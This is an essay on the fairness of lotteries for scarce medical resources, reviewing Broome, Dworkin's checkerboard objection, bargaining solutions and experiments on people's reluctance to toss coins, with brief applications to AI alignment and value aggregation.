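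People might have a claim to a share of control over the rule. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that political fairness requires roughly this, as Westmoreland (1991) explains in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*. If the hospital surveyed 100 people, a 60–40 draw would give each of them a 1% chance of deciding the rule. Unequal claims would change the odds. If ten of the 40 people who favour the longest wait were kidney patients and the hospital counted their claims triple, the draw would be 50–50.

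But a majority vote also gives people equal control, and everyone can have a vote, whereas a hospital can't give everyone a kidney. Defenders of the draw therefore have to explain why an equal vote isn't enough. Their best answer is probably that the same 40% may lose every time. That complaint is serious for a group that loses on most issues, but weaker for people who lose on kidneys and win on other things. The choice between a vote and a draw also isn't neutral. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions only relocates the moral questions, because designers still have to decide who has standing and which procedure to use.

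### Views that should get no chance

Jain and colleagues took from Broome the condition that no claim should have a zero chance. This condition is much harder to accept for moral views. Suppose 2% of respondents want the hospital to put patients of one ethnic group last. If the hospital picked a rule at random for each kidney, with odds that matched the share of respondents who favored each rule, it would put those patients last for about two kidneys in every hundred.

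The hospital could admit only reasonable views to the draw. In *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, Besson (2003) says that a view she considers morally wrong can still be reasonable if someone of goodwill has thought about the question and the view is plausible in that person's circumstances. A view with 40% support might fail this test, and one with 1% support might pass. Robinson recommends first looking for principles that people can agree on, such as human rights, and then using another method to settle the remaining disagreement. A hospital could similarly remove rules that violate human rights and draw between the others. But people will dispute where the limit lies, and designers can't settle that by lot without first deciding which limits to put in the draw.

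Excluding someone's view doesn't weaken their other claims. A patient who wants the hospital to discriminate still has as strong a claim to a kidney as anyone else with the same illness.

### Bargaining instead of drawing

Broome's case for a lottery depends on the fact that a kidney can't be usefully split between patients. A compromise between the rules may be useful, though, because a hospital can award points both for youth and for time on the waiting list.

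Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, criticises two proposals for dealing with moral disagreement. One is to follow the verdict of a "moral parliament", whose members represent the views of the people concerned, and the other is to maximise expected choiceworthiness across society. He argues that both can miss attractive compromises, and that AI systems should aim for the result of a bargain instead.

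Suppose the supporters of "younger first" rate it at 100, "longest wait first" at 0 and the points system at 80. The other side swaps the ratings of the first two rules but also rates the points system at 80. A 60–40 draw is then worth 60 to the first group and 40 to the second, so both would prefer the points system. A majority vote would still choose "younger first", because 60% of voters like it best.

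The Nash solution is one way to make bargaining precise. It maximises the product of each side's gains over what it would get without an agreement. If the hospital would otherwise hold the 60–40 draw, the points system gives gains of 20 and 40, a product of 800. If it would otherwise follow the majority, the supporters of "younger first" already have 100 and no reason to bargain. The prospect of a draw can therefore help a minority negotiate, even if the draw never takes place. If both sides rated the points system at only 30, they would prefer the draw. Bargaining makes lotteries less necessary, but the two sides may still agree to a lottery when there is no good middle option.

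Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply a version of the Nash solution to moral theories that one person finds plausible. They leave open whether it works better than expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use bargaining to support dividing resources between theories in proportion to one's confidence in them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A hospital with 100 kidneys could similarly allocate 60 by one rule and 40 by the other, without leaving the totals to chance. It would still have to explain why two similar patients fell under different rules.

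### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

Dworkin's best-known discussion of this problem is in *Law's Empire* (1986). He asks why Parliament shouldn't respond to British disagreement about abortion by making it a crime only for women born in even years. He calls laws like this "checkerboard" laws.

As Westmoreland explains, Dworkin thinks the birth-year law would be fair if the country were evenly divided, because it would reflect the division. It might also serve justice, since each side would expect fewer injustices than if its opponents won outright. Yet most people would reject it. Dworkin explains this by arguing that a state should have integrity, meaning that one coherent set of principles should justify all its laws. To defend the ban for half of women, Parliament would have to endorse a principle that it rejects for the other half.

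Critics of Dworkin also reject checkerboard laws, but some explain the objection differently. Westmoreland thinks justice is enough to explain it. He denies that justice merely requires the state to minimise the number of injustices, because the state could then convict an innocent person whenever that prevented more injustices elsewhere. Crowe (2007), in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*, suggests that people value integrity because they expect the law to serve some particular set of principles. On any of these accounts, giving each side its share does not justify a checkerboard law.

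A hospital that randomly picks an allocation rule for each kidney is open to a similar objection. On Monday it might treat a 30-year-old ahead of a 60-year-old who has waited longer, and on Tuesday do the reverse for two patients just like them. The hospital could reply that it always follows one principle, which is to settle disputed cases by a draw at known odds. But Parliament could claim the same kind of consistency by announcing a general policy of splitting disputed questions by birth year.

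The hospital has a better reply because kidneys are scarce, and one of its patients has to go without whatever the rule. Parliament could treat all women alike, so the birth-year law creates an avoidable inequality. Many conflicts over AI are closer to the abortion case, because a chatbot can give the same response to everyone who asks for the same controversial kind of help. If it helped 60% of them and refused the rest in order to match public opinion, it would treat similar people differently when nothing was scarce. Broome's argument gives little support to such a lottery.

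Dworkin rejects internal compromises, which mix conflicting principles in one law, but accepts external compromises about which scheme of justice to adopt. Besson develops this distinction and adds that a compromise can also lie in the process instead of the outcome. She suggests that democratic procedures can be understood this way, because they can select one of the competing views without combining them. A single draw between rules would also select one view. If "longest wait first" wins, the hospital applies it to everyone, and no patient can complain that a similar patient was treated under another rule.

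### One draw or many

A single draw gives the minority a chance of winning, but on average it leaves more people with a rule they oppose than majority rule does. If "younger first" wins, the hospital acts against the views of 40% of the public in every disputed case, and if "longest wait first" wins, that rises to 60%. The expected share is 48% (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60), compared with 40% under majority rule.

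Drawing separately for each kidney, instead of once for all of them, makes it very unlikely that one side gets nothing. But it doesn't reduce the expected number of mistakes by either side's standards. Someone who believes in "younger first" would expect an average of about 40 of every 100 disputed kidneys to go to the wrong person with either method.

The hospital could also draw once a year, much as the forum post suggests drawing at intervals. The chance that "longest wait first" never came up in ten years would be less than 1% (0.6¹⁰). All patients in a given year would be under the same rule. The rule might change the next January, but laws also change after elections. The post acknowledges that frequent changes make a person harder to cooperate with, and they would also make it harder for doctors to advise patients who may wait several years.

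The number of hospitals sharing a draw also matters. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrary decisions by algorithms aren't usually a moral concern, but become one when many institutions use the same algorithm or the same data. If "younger first" won a single national draw, patients who had waited longest would lose at every hospital. Separate draws would prevent this, but hospitals in different towns would then treat similar patients differently.

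### When a coin is the wrong response

Even a single draw may be a poor way to choose between options that are incomparable rather than equal. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war, he would still be torn, so the options aren't equal. Wang thinks tossing a coin would be unfitting here. It would be fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if those are incomparable too, because much less depends on the choice.

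The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such cases differently. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal, a relation she calls parity. She and Wang agree that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option. If the student decides to fight, he also decides what sort of person to be, whereas tossing a coin would settle what to do but leave him without a preference. Wang adds that randomising partly releases the decision-maker from accountability. Designers who used a lottery would have to defend that choice, but not the rule that won.

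Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise hard choices. A system that gives each option a single score can only rank one above another or rate them equal. Its uncertainty doesn't help, because it may be as uncertain about a tie as about a hard choice. Wang proposes giving the system several reward models, each with a slightly different but permissible weighting of the same objectives. If every model scores the same patient highest, the system has a preference. If every model scores the patients equally, there is a tie, and if the models' rankings differ, the choice is hard. Wang hasn't tested this, but a hospital with such a system could flip a coin to settle ties and refer hard choices to people.

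Survey data have the same limitation. Someone who picks the younger patient may prefer her, or may be torn and pick arbitrarily. Suppose 40 of every 100 respondents were torn and split evenly. The 60–40 result would then include only 40 people who favoured the younger patient and 20 who favoured the other, which would support odds of two to one instead of three to two.

Wang's objection to coins applies most clearly to one person who is torn. A public that splits 60–40 may consist of people who are sure of their views, and it can't resolve its disagreement the way Sartre's student might. Still, citizens have time to discuss a rule for all future kidneys before a hospital adopts it. This is a problem for drawing lots between values, because the checkerboard objection favours a single draw that binds everyone, but the case for deliberating instead gets stronger the more people a draw binds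 and the longer it lasts. A coin is easier to defend in urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, because nobody has time to deliberate. But those decisions recur, and a fresh toss each time would treat similar people differently.

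## Experiments in which people call the reasons equal but refuse the coin

An emergency should be one of the easier situations in which to defend a coin toss, because nobody has time to look for better reasons. Keren and Teigen used the same emergency in most of their ten experiments. A 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man arrive at a small hospital in critical condition after their cars collided. Both need intensive care at once, but only one unit is free. One doctor wants to save the woman because the man caused the accident. Another wants to save the man because he probably has more years left to live. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

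Keren and Teigen gave this story to 119 students at a Dutch technical university. They asked 61 of them which doctor they agreed with, and 59.0% chose the third. They asked the other 58 what the hospital should do. In this group's version, the third doctor also recommended a coin toss, but only 17.2% chose it. More than half chose to save the man, and 29.3% chose to save the woman.

### The gap between judgement and choice

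Each student answered only one of the two questions, so nobody called the reasons equal and then refused the coin. The evidence comes from comparing the two groups. Assuming the groups were alike, at least 42% of the students (59.0 − 17.2) would have called the reasons equal and refused the coin if asked both questions. Students who had just called the reasons equal might have chosen the coin merely to seem consistent, and using separate groups avoids this problem.

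In a second story, one kidney is available for two patients. John is 50 and his transplant has a 75% chance of success, while Robert is 57 and his has an 85% chance. Among 152 students, 52.6% of those who judged the arguments called them equally strong, and 26.3% of those who chose took the coin. The table shows results for every experiment that offered a coin and asked both questions about the same story.

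| Story | Called the reasons equal | Chose the coin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 59.0% | 17.2% | 42 |
| Accident, asking what is most fair | 75.6% | 35.6% | 40 |
| Kidney | 52.6% | 26.3% | 26 |
| Order of authors on an article | 42.2% | 30.2% | 12 |
| Theatre or concert | 42.3% | 51.9% | −10 |
| Accident, woman aged 59 | 60.6% | 23.2% | 37 |
| The same, with stubborn doctors | 71.7% | 47.9% | 24 |
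| The same, asking if there is a better option | 57.1% | 40.4% | 17 |
| Accident, without the third doctor | 66.7% | 30.0% | 37 |

Support for the coin in the basic accident story ranged from 17% to 31% across experiments, probably because the students came from different colleges. Small differences between experiments therefore mean little, and comparisons within an experiment are more reliable.

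A student who calls the reasons equal and refuses the coin may be consistent. She may think the arguments are about equally strong but lean slightly towards saving the man, and the judgement question gave her no way to say so. In the first experiment, support for saving the man was 29 points higher among those who chose than among those who judged, while support for saving the woman was only 13 points higher. Some students may therefore have slightly preferred saving the man. In the kidney story the extra choices split almost evenly, but individual students could still have leaned one way or the other.

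The third doctor might also have persuaded students to call the reasons equal. But in a later experiment, the story ended with the first two doctors disagreeing, and 67% of those who judged the story still called the reasons equally strong.

### What made the coin more acceptable

The gap shrank when less was at stake. In one story, two authors each want to be listed first on an article, one because he had the idea and the other because he did most of the work. In another, two friends can't decide between a play and a jazz concert. Neither gap was statistically significant, and in the second story more students chose the coin than called the reasons equal. But with only about 64 students in each group, the 12-point gap in the authorship story could still be real.

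These stories also differ from the accident in who takes the risk. The authors and the friends would toss a coin over their own affairs, and each could agree to it beforehand, whereas the doctors would toss one over two strangers who can't consent. So the students may have been responding to whether the people affected could consent, as well as to the stakes.

More students accepted the coin when the story stressed that the doctors were deadlocked. In the version where the woman is 59, the share accepting it rose from 23.2% to 47.9% when both doctors were stubbornly attached to their views, and to 40.4% when the third doctor asked whether there was any better alternative to a random device. This is encouraging for lotteries between values, since people in a value conflict often hold firm views and can't persuade each other. But even with stubborn doctors, slightly more than half of the students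 refused the coin.

Wording had a larger effect. Keren and Teigen gave three groups the accident story and the options of saving the woman, saving the man, or a third option that was worded differently for each group. Only 30% chose to "toss a coin", while 67% chose to use "a random device" and 78% chose to give both victims "an equal chance". In a fourth group, which judged the reasons, 67% called them equal, the same share that chose the "random device".

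The last of these phrases is ambiguous, because a student could support an equal chance as an aim without thinking of any procedure. The result for "random device" is harder to explain away, because a coin is a random device.

In another experiment, participants ranked four ways for the doctors to break their deadlock: tossing a coin, having a nurse draw a name blindly, picking a room number at random, or asking the nurse to decide. The coin came first most often, whether people ranked the methods by preference (35%), fairness (39%) or randomness (51%). So people's objection to the coin doesn't seem to come from thinking that another random method is fairer, though participants in this experiment couldn't reject all four methods. Some people evidently liked having a person decide, since asking the nurse was the first preference of 29%, although only 10% thought it the most random method.

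Participants also found the coin more acceptable when the doctor might be biased. In a version of the kidney story where Robert is 59, they rated each option from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). When the doctor knew neither patient, flipping a coin averaged 3.73, and giving the kidney to either man averaged about 6.4. When one patient was a distant relative of the doctor, the coin's average rose to 5.53, but giving the kidney to the relative still averaged about 6. Participants therefore did not see the coin as clearly better than a choice that looked like favouritism. Ratings of the coin also varied much more than those of the other options, so participants disagreed strongly about it even though its average was near the middle of the scale.

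### What made little difference

Most students still did not choose the coin when asked which option was most fair. The 35.6% who did were twice the share in the first experiment, but these students came from a different college. Another group at that college got the usual question about the accident, and 31% of them chose the coin, so the word "fair" may have had very little effect.

Students were also no more likely to choose the coin when losing the toss no longer meant certain death. In this version, the hospital has a modern unit that gives a patient an 80% chance of survival and an old one that gives 40%, and the coin would decide who gets the modern unit. Of the students given this version, 29% chose the coin, compared with 31% in the usual version. With 45 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

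The most surprising result comes from a story with two middle-aged women, no information about who caused the accident, and so no reason to prefer either woman. Students who read this story first rated the doctors' decision to toss a coin at only 3.03 out of 10 for acceptability, compared with 3.31 among students who read the original story first.

The ratings changed once students had both stories to compare. Those who read about the two women second rated the coin 5.51, and those who read the original story second rated it 1.70. Fairness ratings followed the same pattern. People apparently see that a coin suits identical patients better than patients with different things in their favour, but only when something draws their attention to the difference.

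### The rituals of reason

Elster had already suggested that people reject lotteries, even when the arguments for them are good, because they want clear and decisive reasons for what they do. He wrote, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." After a close decision, people tend to rearrange the arguments in their memory until the option they chose looks clearly better. Sometimes, before choosing, they look for a point of view from which one option has an obvious advantage.

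Elster describes an unpublished experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people could take one of two apartments or keep looking and risk losing both. In the first version, both apartments were good, but one was cheaper and the other was closer to campus. In the second, both were fairly poor, but one was cheaper and closer than the other. More people kept looking in the first version, even though its apartments were better, so they seem to have wanted an easy decision more than a good apartment.

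The search for reasons can also do harm. Elster's example is a custody dispute in which both parents are fit to raise the child. A court could spend months trying to find out which is slightly better, while the parents become more hostile and the child suffers. Elster thinks a lottery would often be better for the child, and he calls the refusal to consider one an "addiction to reason".

A milder version of the same habit appears in football. Keren and Teigen recount that Italy won its 1968 European championship semi-final against the Soviet Union by a coin toss, and that penalty kicks later replaced the toss. They think penalties are also largely a matter of luck, but that people accept them because they look like a test of skill.

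Courts are stricter about coin tosses. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge who tossed a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas. The judge consented to a public censure in the Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Brown* (2003). Keren and Teigen also write that a New York judge was censured after a coin toss decided whether a man would spend 20 or 30 days in jail. But the censure mentioned in Time magazine's report on the toss was from the year before, for inviting a murder suspect to stay overnight at his home.

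The Supreme Court of Virginia explained its objection in more detail when it removed Judge James Michael Shull from office in 2007. Shull had tossed a coin in the courtroom to decide which of two parents would have their children for the better part of a holiday, after the parents couldn't agree. He argued that neither parent had objected and that he had wanted to encourage them to settle the matter themselves. The court thought the toss demeaned the parents, damaged public confidence, and suggested that courts "do not decide cases on their merits". It did not claim that the toss was biased or that the wrong parent had won.

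The court removed Shull mainly because he had twice made a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom to show him a wound, which it considered worse than the coin toss. It also took into account earlier complaints about how he treated people. Courts have sometimes approved of drawing lots. Elster reports that an English decision of 1665 allowed deadlocked juries to draw lots instead of going to a retrial, although by the eighteenth century this was a serious misdemeanour. Keren and Teigen cite an American case from 1841 in which a judge found a man guilty over the killing of people thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat, because nobody had drawn lots to choose them. Judges must decide on the evidence and the law, so these cases don't show that a hospital should never toss a coin.

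The demand for reasons explains several of the experimental results. People need less justification for an evening out than for letting somebody die, and they use the coin more readily when a story makes clear that no better argument will emerge. The demand for reasons doesn't easily explain the low rating for the two women, since no reason favored either of them. Perhaps students assumed that the doctors could find one, such as which woman was more badly hurt. The wording result is a more serious problem for this explanation, because a "random device" gives the loser no more reasons than a coin does.

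### Responsibility and protected values

Another explanation is that someone who tosses a coin gives up control but is still responsible for the outcome. The doctor who tosses it will still have to answer for the death, but can't say why this patient died and not the other. Keren and Teigen describe an experiment by Beattie and colleagues in which participants imagined being the trustee of an estate, with one antique piano to leave to one of two daughters. 63% preferred that somebody else toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. The coin may have been popular because it relieved the trustee of the decision, but the stakes were also lower than in a choice between two patients' lives.

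Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, asked Swiss university students to describe a difficult real-life choice between two options and encouraged 106 of them to use a coin. The students could ignore the result and decide for themselves, but 57% still didn't want to use the coin. Refusals were more common when the decision also affected other people (70.8%) than when it affected only the student (44.8%).

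We would expect this difference if people worry about having to justify themselves to others. But the students supplied their own decisions, and those that affected other people may have differed in other ways, such as being harder. Responsibility also can't fully explain Keren and Teigen's results. In the story of the two women, the students only rated what the doctors had done, so they had no decision of their own to justify, but they still rated the coin toss poorly. They may have thought the doctors were avoiding their responsibility, which is a slightly different objection.

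Keren and Teigen also consider **protected values**, which people refuse to trade against others. If life is one of them, people may find it offensive to stake a life on a coin toss, even when the loser would still have a 40% chance of survival. This explains why the version with two intensive care units changed nothing and why a coin is acceptable for choosing a concert. But lives were at stake in every version of the accident and kidney stories, and support for randomising still changed with the wording, the deadlock and the doctor's family ties. Jaffé and colleagues also found refusals for personal decisions, which suggests that people can dislike a coin even when no life depends on it.

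### Liking the principle and disliking the toss

Keren and Teigen explain the effect of wording with a psychological theory that people tend to focus on an action's purpose when they think about it in general terms, and pay more attention to how it would be done when they imagine it in detail. The phrase "an equal chance" makes people think of fairness, while "toss a coin" makes them picture a doctor with a coin in an emergency room.

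A simpler explanation is that people may find coins frivolous because they associate them with games and gambling. The ranking experiment counts somewhat against this, since the coin ranked above the other methods. But drawing a name blindly or picking a room number isn't very dignified either. Keren and Teigen didn't test a formal draw with published rules and a witness, which is closer to what a hospital would probably use.

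Given the wording result, a public institution such as a hospital could win approval for "random allocation" and then lose it when patients learned what it involved in practice. The experiment can't show which answer reflects people's considered view, because no participant saw both descriptions.

Keren and Teigen favor the explanation that two kinds of fairness conflict. **Distributional fairness** concerns what each party receives, including equal chances, and a fair coin fully satisfies it. **Procedural fairness** concerns how the decision is reached, for example by reasons that can be stated, which a coin toss doesn't provide. They think most people give procedural fairness more weight in decisions about life and death.

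Keren and Teigen support this with an unpublished experiment in which a doctor weighs two treatments for a single cancer patient, can't decide between them and tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this too, although they give no figures. Nobody was competing with the patient, so the objection can't have been that the coin treated one person worse than another. Similarly, many students refused a coin for personal decisions even when nobody else was affected.

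The explanation also fits the case of the doctor with a relative. Reasons normally make a decision fairer, but not if the person weighing them is biased. Keren and Teigen conclude that people accept a coin more readily as a way to prevent injustice than as a way to do justice. If so, the argument that a lottery prevents prejudice may persuade more of the public than Broome's argument that it partly satisfies each patient's claim.

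Still, Keren and Teigen never measured procedural fairness separately. They inferred it from people's rejection of a procedure with equal chances, so the explanation partly restates what it is meant to explain. Like the demand for reasons, it also has difficulty accounting for the "random device". The most plausible account is probably that people want important decisions to rest on reasons but object much less when the description doesn't make them imagine the toss.

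### How far the results reach

Most participants were Dutch students, usually 35 to 80 per group, and seven of the ten experiments used versions of the same accident. Repeating a story shows that the reaction to it is reliable, but is weaker evidence about other cases. The emergencies also ruled out waiting, which Keren and Teigen think people would normally do when they can't decide. Later researchers using other designs have sometimes found more support for the coin.

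All ten experiments were hypothetical, and it is unclear whether this made people seem more or less willing to randomise than they really are. Jaffé and colleagues asked 126 people how likely they were to toss a coin in imaginary choices between things like films and hotels, and the average answer was about 32%. For a real decision they had to make soon, their average willingness to use a random aid was about 17%. This suggests that hypothetical questions exaggerate people's willingness to randomise. But these decisions were mostly about people's own purchases and plans, and somebody who really had to choose which patient would die might be more willing to leave it to chance than somebody imagining the choice.

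No AI system appears in any of the stories. The participants judged doctors, whom people expect to have reasons and to answer for their decisions. The participants might expect something different from a machine.

In one respect, though, the accident story is closer to the problem of alignment than the story of the two middle-aged women, whose claims are identical. It is a value conflict, in which one doctor thinks that the person at fault should bear the consequences and the other wants to save as many years of life as possible. Of the 48 students in the first experiment who refused the coin, 65% would have saved the man and 35% the woman, much like the public's 60–40 split in the kidney example.

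The word "equal" may therefore be misleading. Students who thought that fault and life expectancy couldn't be compared had no option for saying so, and "equally strong" was the nearest answer. They could refuse the coin without contradicting their judgement, because being unable to rank two principles isn't the same as finding them equal. The comparative ratings suggest that people see such a difference. Students who had already read about the two women rated the coin only 1.70 out of 10 when the choice was between the woman who was not at fault and the man with longer to live.

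Even in the accident story, the coin toss determines which patient lives. Keren and Teigen didn't ask whether the hospital could draw once between two rules, "spare the innocent" and "save the most years", and then apply the winning rule to everyone. This would still leave the choice of rule to chance, but the doctors could give each later patient a reason for the decision.

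## Later experiments and public surveys with mixed results

Most of Keren and Teigen's students refused to toss a coin when a life was at stake, but Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation* (2025), found that a majority favored tossing one in a similar emergency. In their story, Sally comes to a fork in a jungle path with one dose of antidote and an aspirin. A king cobra has bitten Ms Smith, who is on the left path, and Ms Jones, who is on the right path with her husband. Mr Jones has a mild headache that will go away by itself in half an hour. Sally can either go left and save Ms Smith, or go right, save Ms Jones and cure Mr Jones's headache.

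Kneer and Viehoff asked 109 Americans whether Sally should go left, go right or flip a coin. In the group that read about the mild headache, 55.2% chose the coin. A second group read that Mr Jones had caught a disease that would give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treated him immediately. Only 21.6% of this group chose the coin, while 66.7% chose right. The remaining 12% chose left, which saved no more lives than going right and meant Mr Jones went untreated. They may have been careless or disliked Sally choosing whom to save on the basis of a headache.

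### Benefits too small to count

The headaches test an idea from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In her example, someone has enough medicine to save either A or B from a fatal illness. If B gets it, enough will be left to cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is no reason to deny A an equal chance of survival. She calls such benefits **irrelevant utilities**, which are worth having but too small to affect a decision about who lives. Bradley took the opposite view of a nearly identical case.

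Philosophers who agree that small benefits can't outweigh a life still disagree about ties. Some hold that the two lives cancel out, leaving only the headache to consider, so Sally should go right. Others think a headache never counts in a choice between lives, even when the lives balance. The answers from the first group of participants fit the second view better, though 55% is a modest majority. Agreement was much stronger in another of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, where 94% of 77 participants answered that no number of people with a nearly harmless cyst on the hand would outweigh ten people with fatal appendicitis.

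These findings don't show that Kamm is right, since the public may be mistaken. Kneer and Viehoff think the findings still matter, because the legitimacy of a health policy depends partly on whether citizens can accept its principles. Their earlier paper, *Are there Irrelevant Utilities?* (2023), found that some people valued equal chances over a slightly better outcome, depending on how much better it was.

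*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports a larger version of the snake-bite experiment, with 309 participants. When the alternative also cured a mild headache, 65.4% chose the coin, compared with 36.6% when the alternative prevented the weekly headaches. Telling the story in the first or the third person made no significant difference. If people avoided the coin mainly because they didn't want to be responsible for the result, we might expect them to choose it less often in the first person.

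Two further experiments, with 323 participants, set the choice in an emergency service. A shift leader has one ambulance and two accidents, and at each accident a driver will become paraplegic without quick treatment. When a second person at one accident had a bruised ankle, about half the participants chose to flip a coin. When the second person would lose a finger, about 60% sent the ambulance to that accident, and about a third still chose to flip a coin.

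In another version, the finger belonged to one of the drivers, and nearly everyone sent the ambulance to that driver. The total harm was the same as before, so participants weren't just adding up injuries. They seem to have thought that the threat to a driver's own finger strengthened that driver's claim, whereas a bystander's finger was a separate reason that some of them were willing to ignore. This resembles Broome's distinction between claims and other reasons.

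The last experiment asked 207 people where to shoot down a terrorist drone. Either choice would kill five civilians in a building, but one of the buildings was special. When it was special only because of its beautiful garden, 54% chose to flip a coin rather than pick a building. When it was a landmark, only 18% did. In both versions, more than 91% said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims.

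These participants answered both questions, unlike Keren and Teigen's students, so at least 73% of those who read about the landmark (82 + 91 − 100) must have both called the claims equal and refused the coin toss. Those answers are consistent, because losing a landmark is a reason to aim elsewhere even though a landmark has no claim to anything. People who agree that claims are equal may therefore still refuse a lottery because something other than the claims is at stake.

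The same explanation doesn't work as well for the Dutch students. Keren and Teigen asked them whether the doctors' arguments were equally strong, and those arguments could include any reason the students cared about, so the comparison left out nothing like the landmark. The snake-bite results also don't show how many people would toss a coin over an exact tie, because one side always had something extra. The share might well be higher than 65%, but it would be unwise to assume so, because Keren and Teigen's students rated the coin poorly even for two similar women.

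### What people mean when they choose the coin

The patients in *Indecision Modeling* differed in more ways. Participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney after seeing each one's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. In the first study, 62 people could pick either patient or choose to flip a coin, while another 60 had to pick a patient. Everyone answered 15 questions. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

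Comparing the two groups helps to show whether people chose the coin only when they had no preference. If so, people who would have chosen the coin should split evenly between the two patients when they have to pick. Dividing the first group's coin answers equally gives the less popular patient (the one with fewer votes in each question) 22.7% of the votes, but that patient got 16.6% in the group that had to pick. Assuming the groups were alike, people who would have taken the coin split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient when they couldn't have it.

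Many of those who chose the coin were therefore leaning towards one of the patients. Evidently, people can choose a coin without judging that there is a tie. They can also judge that there is a tie and still reject the coin, as Keren and Teigen's students did when they called the reasons equal.

Whether a survey lets people say they are undecided can change which option wins, a practical problem for anyone who wants to build public preferences into an AI system. *Indecision Modeling* gives an example in which 16 people vote and option X beats option Y by 10 to 6. When the same people may also answer that they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people don't choose. Counting each undecided person as half a vote for each side makes Y the winner. Forcing people to choose may therefore turn weak leanings into votes, while letting them abstain may miss those leanings altogether.

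The researchers considered several reasons for indecision and turned them into five mathematical models. In each model, a person gives a score to each of three responses: *S*₁ for choosing the first patient, *S*₂ for choosing the second and *S*₀ for the coin. The probability of response *r* is

*p*_r = e^(*S*_r) / (e^(*S*₀) + e^(*S*₁) + e^(*S*₂))

so a higher score makes a response more likely but not certain. The models differ in how they set the scores.

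In the simplest model, people choose the coin when the patients seem almost equally deserving. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values a person places on treating each patient, then *S*₁ = *u*₁ − *u*₂, *S*₂ = *u*₂ − *u*₁, and *S*₀ is a fixed threshold λ. If λ is 0.5, the person chooses the coin 45% of the time when the two values are equal, 35% when they differ by 1, and 8% when they differ by 3. In a second model, people choose the coin when the difference is large. The researchers admit that this is counterintuitive and include it for completeness.

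Two more models depend on how good the options are, not on the difference between them. People may choose the coin because neither patient seems a good candidate, or because both seem so good that rejecting either is painful. In the fifth model, people choose the coin when the patients' advantages conflict. Each patient's score is their smallest advantage over the other on any single feature. If the younger patient also drinks more, each patient is worse on one feature, so both get negative scores and the coin becomes more attractive. Psychologists have also found that people in moral dilemmas often "do not want to play god" and would like someone or something else to take responsibility.

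The vote counts are evidence against the common assumption that indecision is just a tie, but they don't by themselves show which of the other explanations is right. The conflict model is the most interesting for value conflicts because it suggests that people turn to chance when their own principles conflict. Keren and Teigen's accident story is a problem for this model, because most students refused the coin even though fault and life expectancy favoured different victims. The model can fit this result if λ is low enough, but then it no longer explains why conflict would make a coin acceptable.

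### Random allocation as a disguise

People can also prefer chance for less respectable reasons. Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, cite earlier research in which people used random allocation to avoid responsibility and justified unequal divisions by the supposed result of a coin toss. The researchers wanted to know whether people would also use random allocation to discriminate between patients without admitting it.

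In one study, 2,296 people considered 19 pairs of patients who both needed the last ventilator during a viral pandemic. The patients in each pair differed in only one feature, such as age, occupation or whether they had young children, and the instructions emphasised that their medical prognosis was the same. Participants could give the ventilator to either patient or allocate it at random.

When both patients arrived together, participants chose random allocation about half the time. It was most popular where the difference between the patients seemed least relevant. When one patient gave to charity and the other didn't, 61.7% chose it, compared with 50.4% when one was an organ donor and 42.0% when one had evaded taxes. When participants chose a patient instead, 74% of their choices were the ones the researchers had expected. Of all participants, 4.2% always allocated at random and 7.2%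 never did. The other 89% chose random allocation for some pairs but not others, so most of them can't have been following a general rule for or against lotteries.

The test for hidden discrimination used a different situation, in which one patient had arrived first and was already due to receive the ventilator. Suppose a participant wants to save a mother of young children, but the ventilator is assigned to a childless patient. Openly reassigning it looks harsh, while proposing a random draw looks fair and raises the mother's chance from zero to 50%. If the ventilator is already assigned to the mother, the same participant can leave it with her. Someone who randomises only in the first case is using the draw to favour the mother while appearing fair.

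Gradwohl and colleagues found no such pattern. Participants were more likely to let a patient they favoured keep the ventilator, but they didn't propose a draw more often when the other patient had it. Those who discriminated did so openly. This is mildly reassuring about lotteries, though people have little reason to hide their preferences in an anonymous online survey. An official whose decisions are public has much more to gain from using a draw to hide favouritism.

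Participants may have discriminated so openly partly because of the study's design. In *Pandemic triage scenarios reveal surprising insights into explicit discrimination in moral decision-making*, Kara-Yakoubian (2024) points out that participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for or disliked randomness in general. Someone who learns only one fact about two patients could easily think the researchers want them to use it. If so, true support for random allocation between such patients may be higher than half.

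### What the public surveys asked

Lotteries did much worse in the surveys. For *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021, when most of the countries were just beginning to vaccinate against COVID-19. Half the respondents read about a clinic that had 500 doses of vaccine for its 1,000 nurses and would choose who got them by drawing names at random from a large container.

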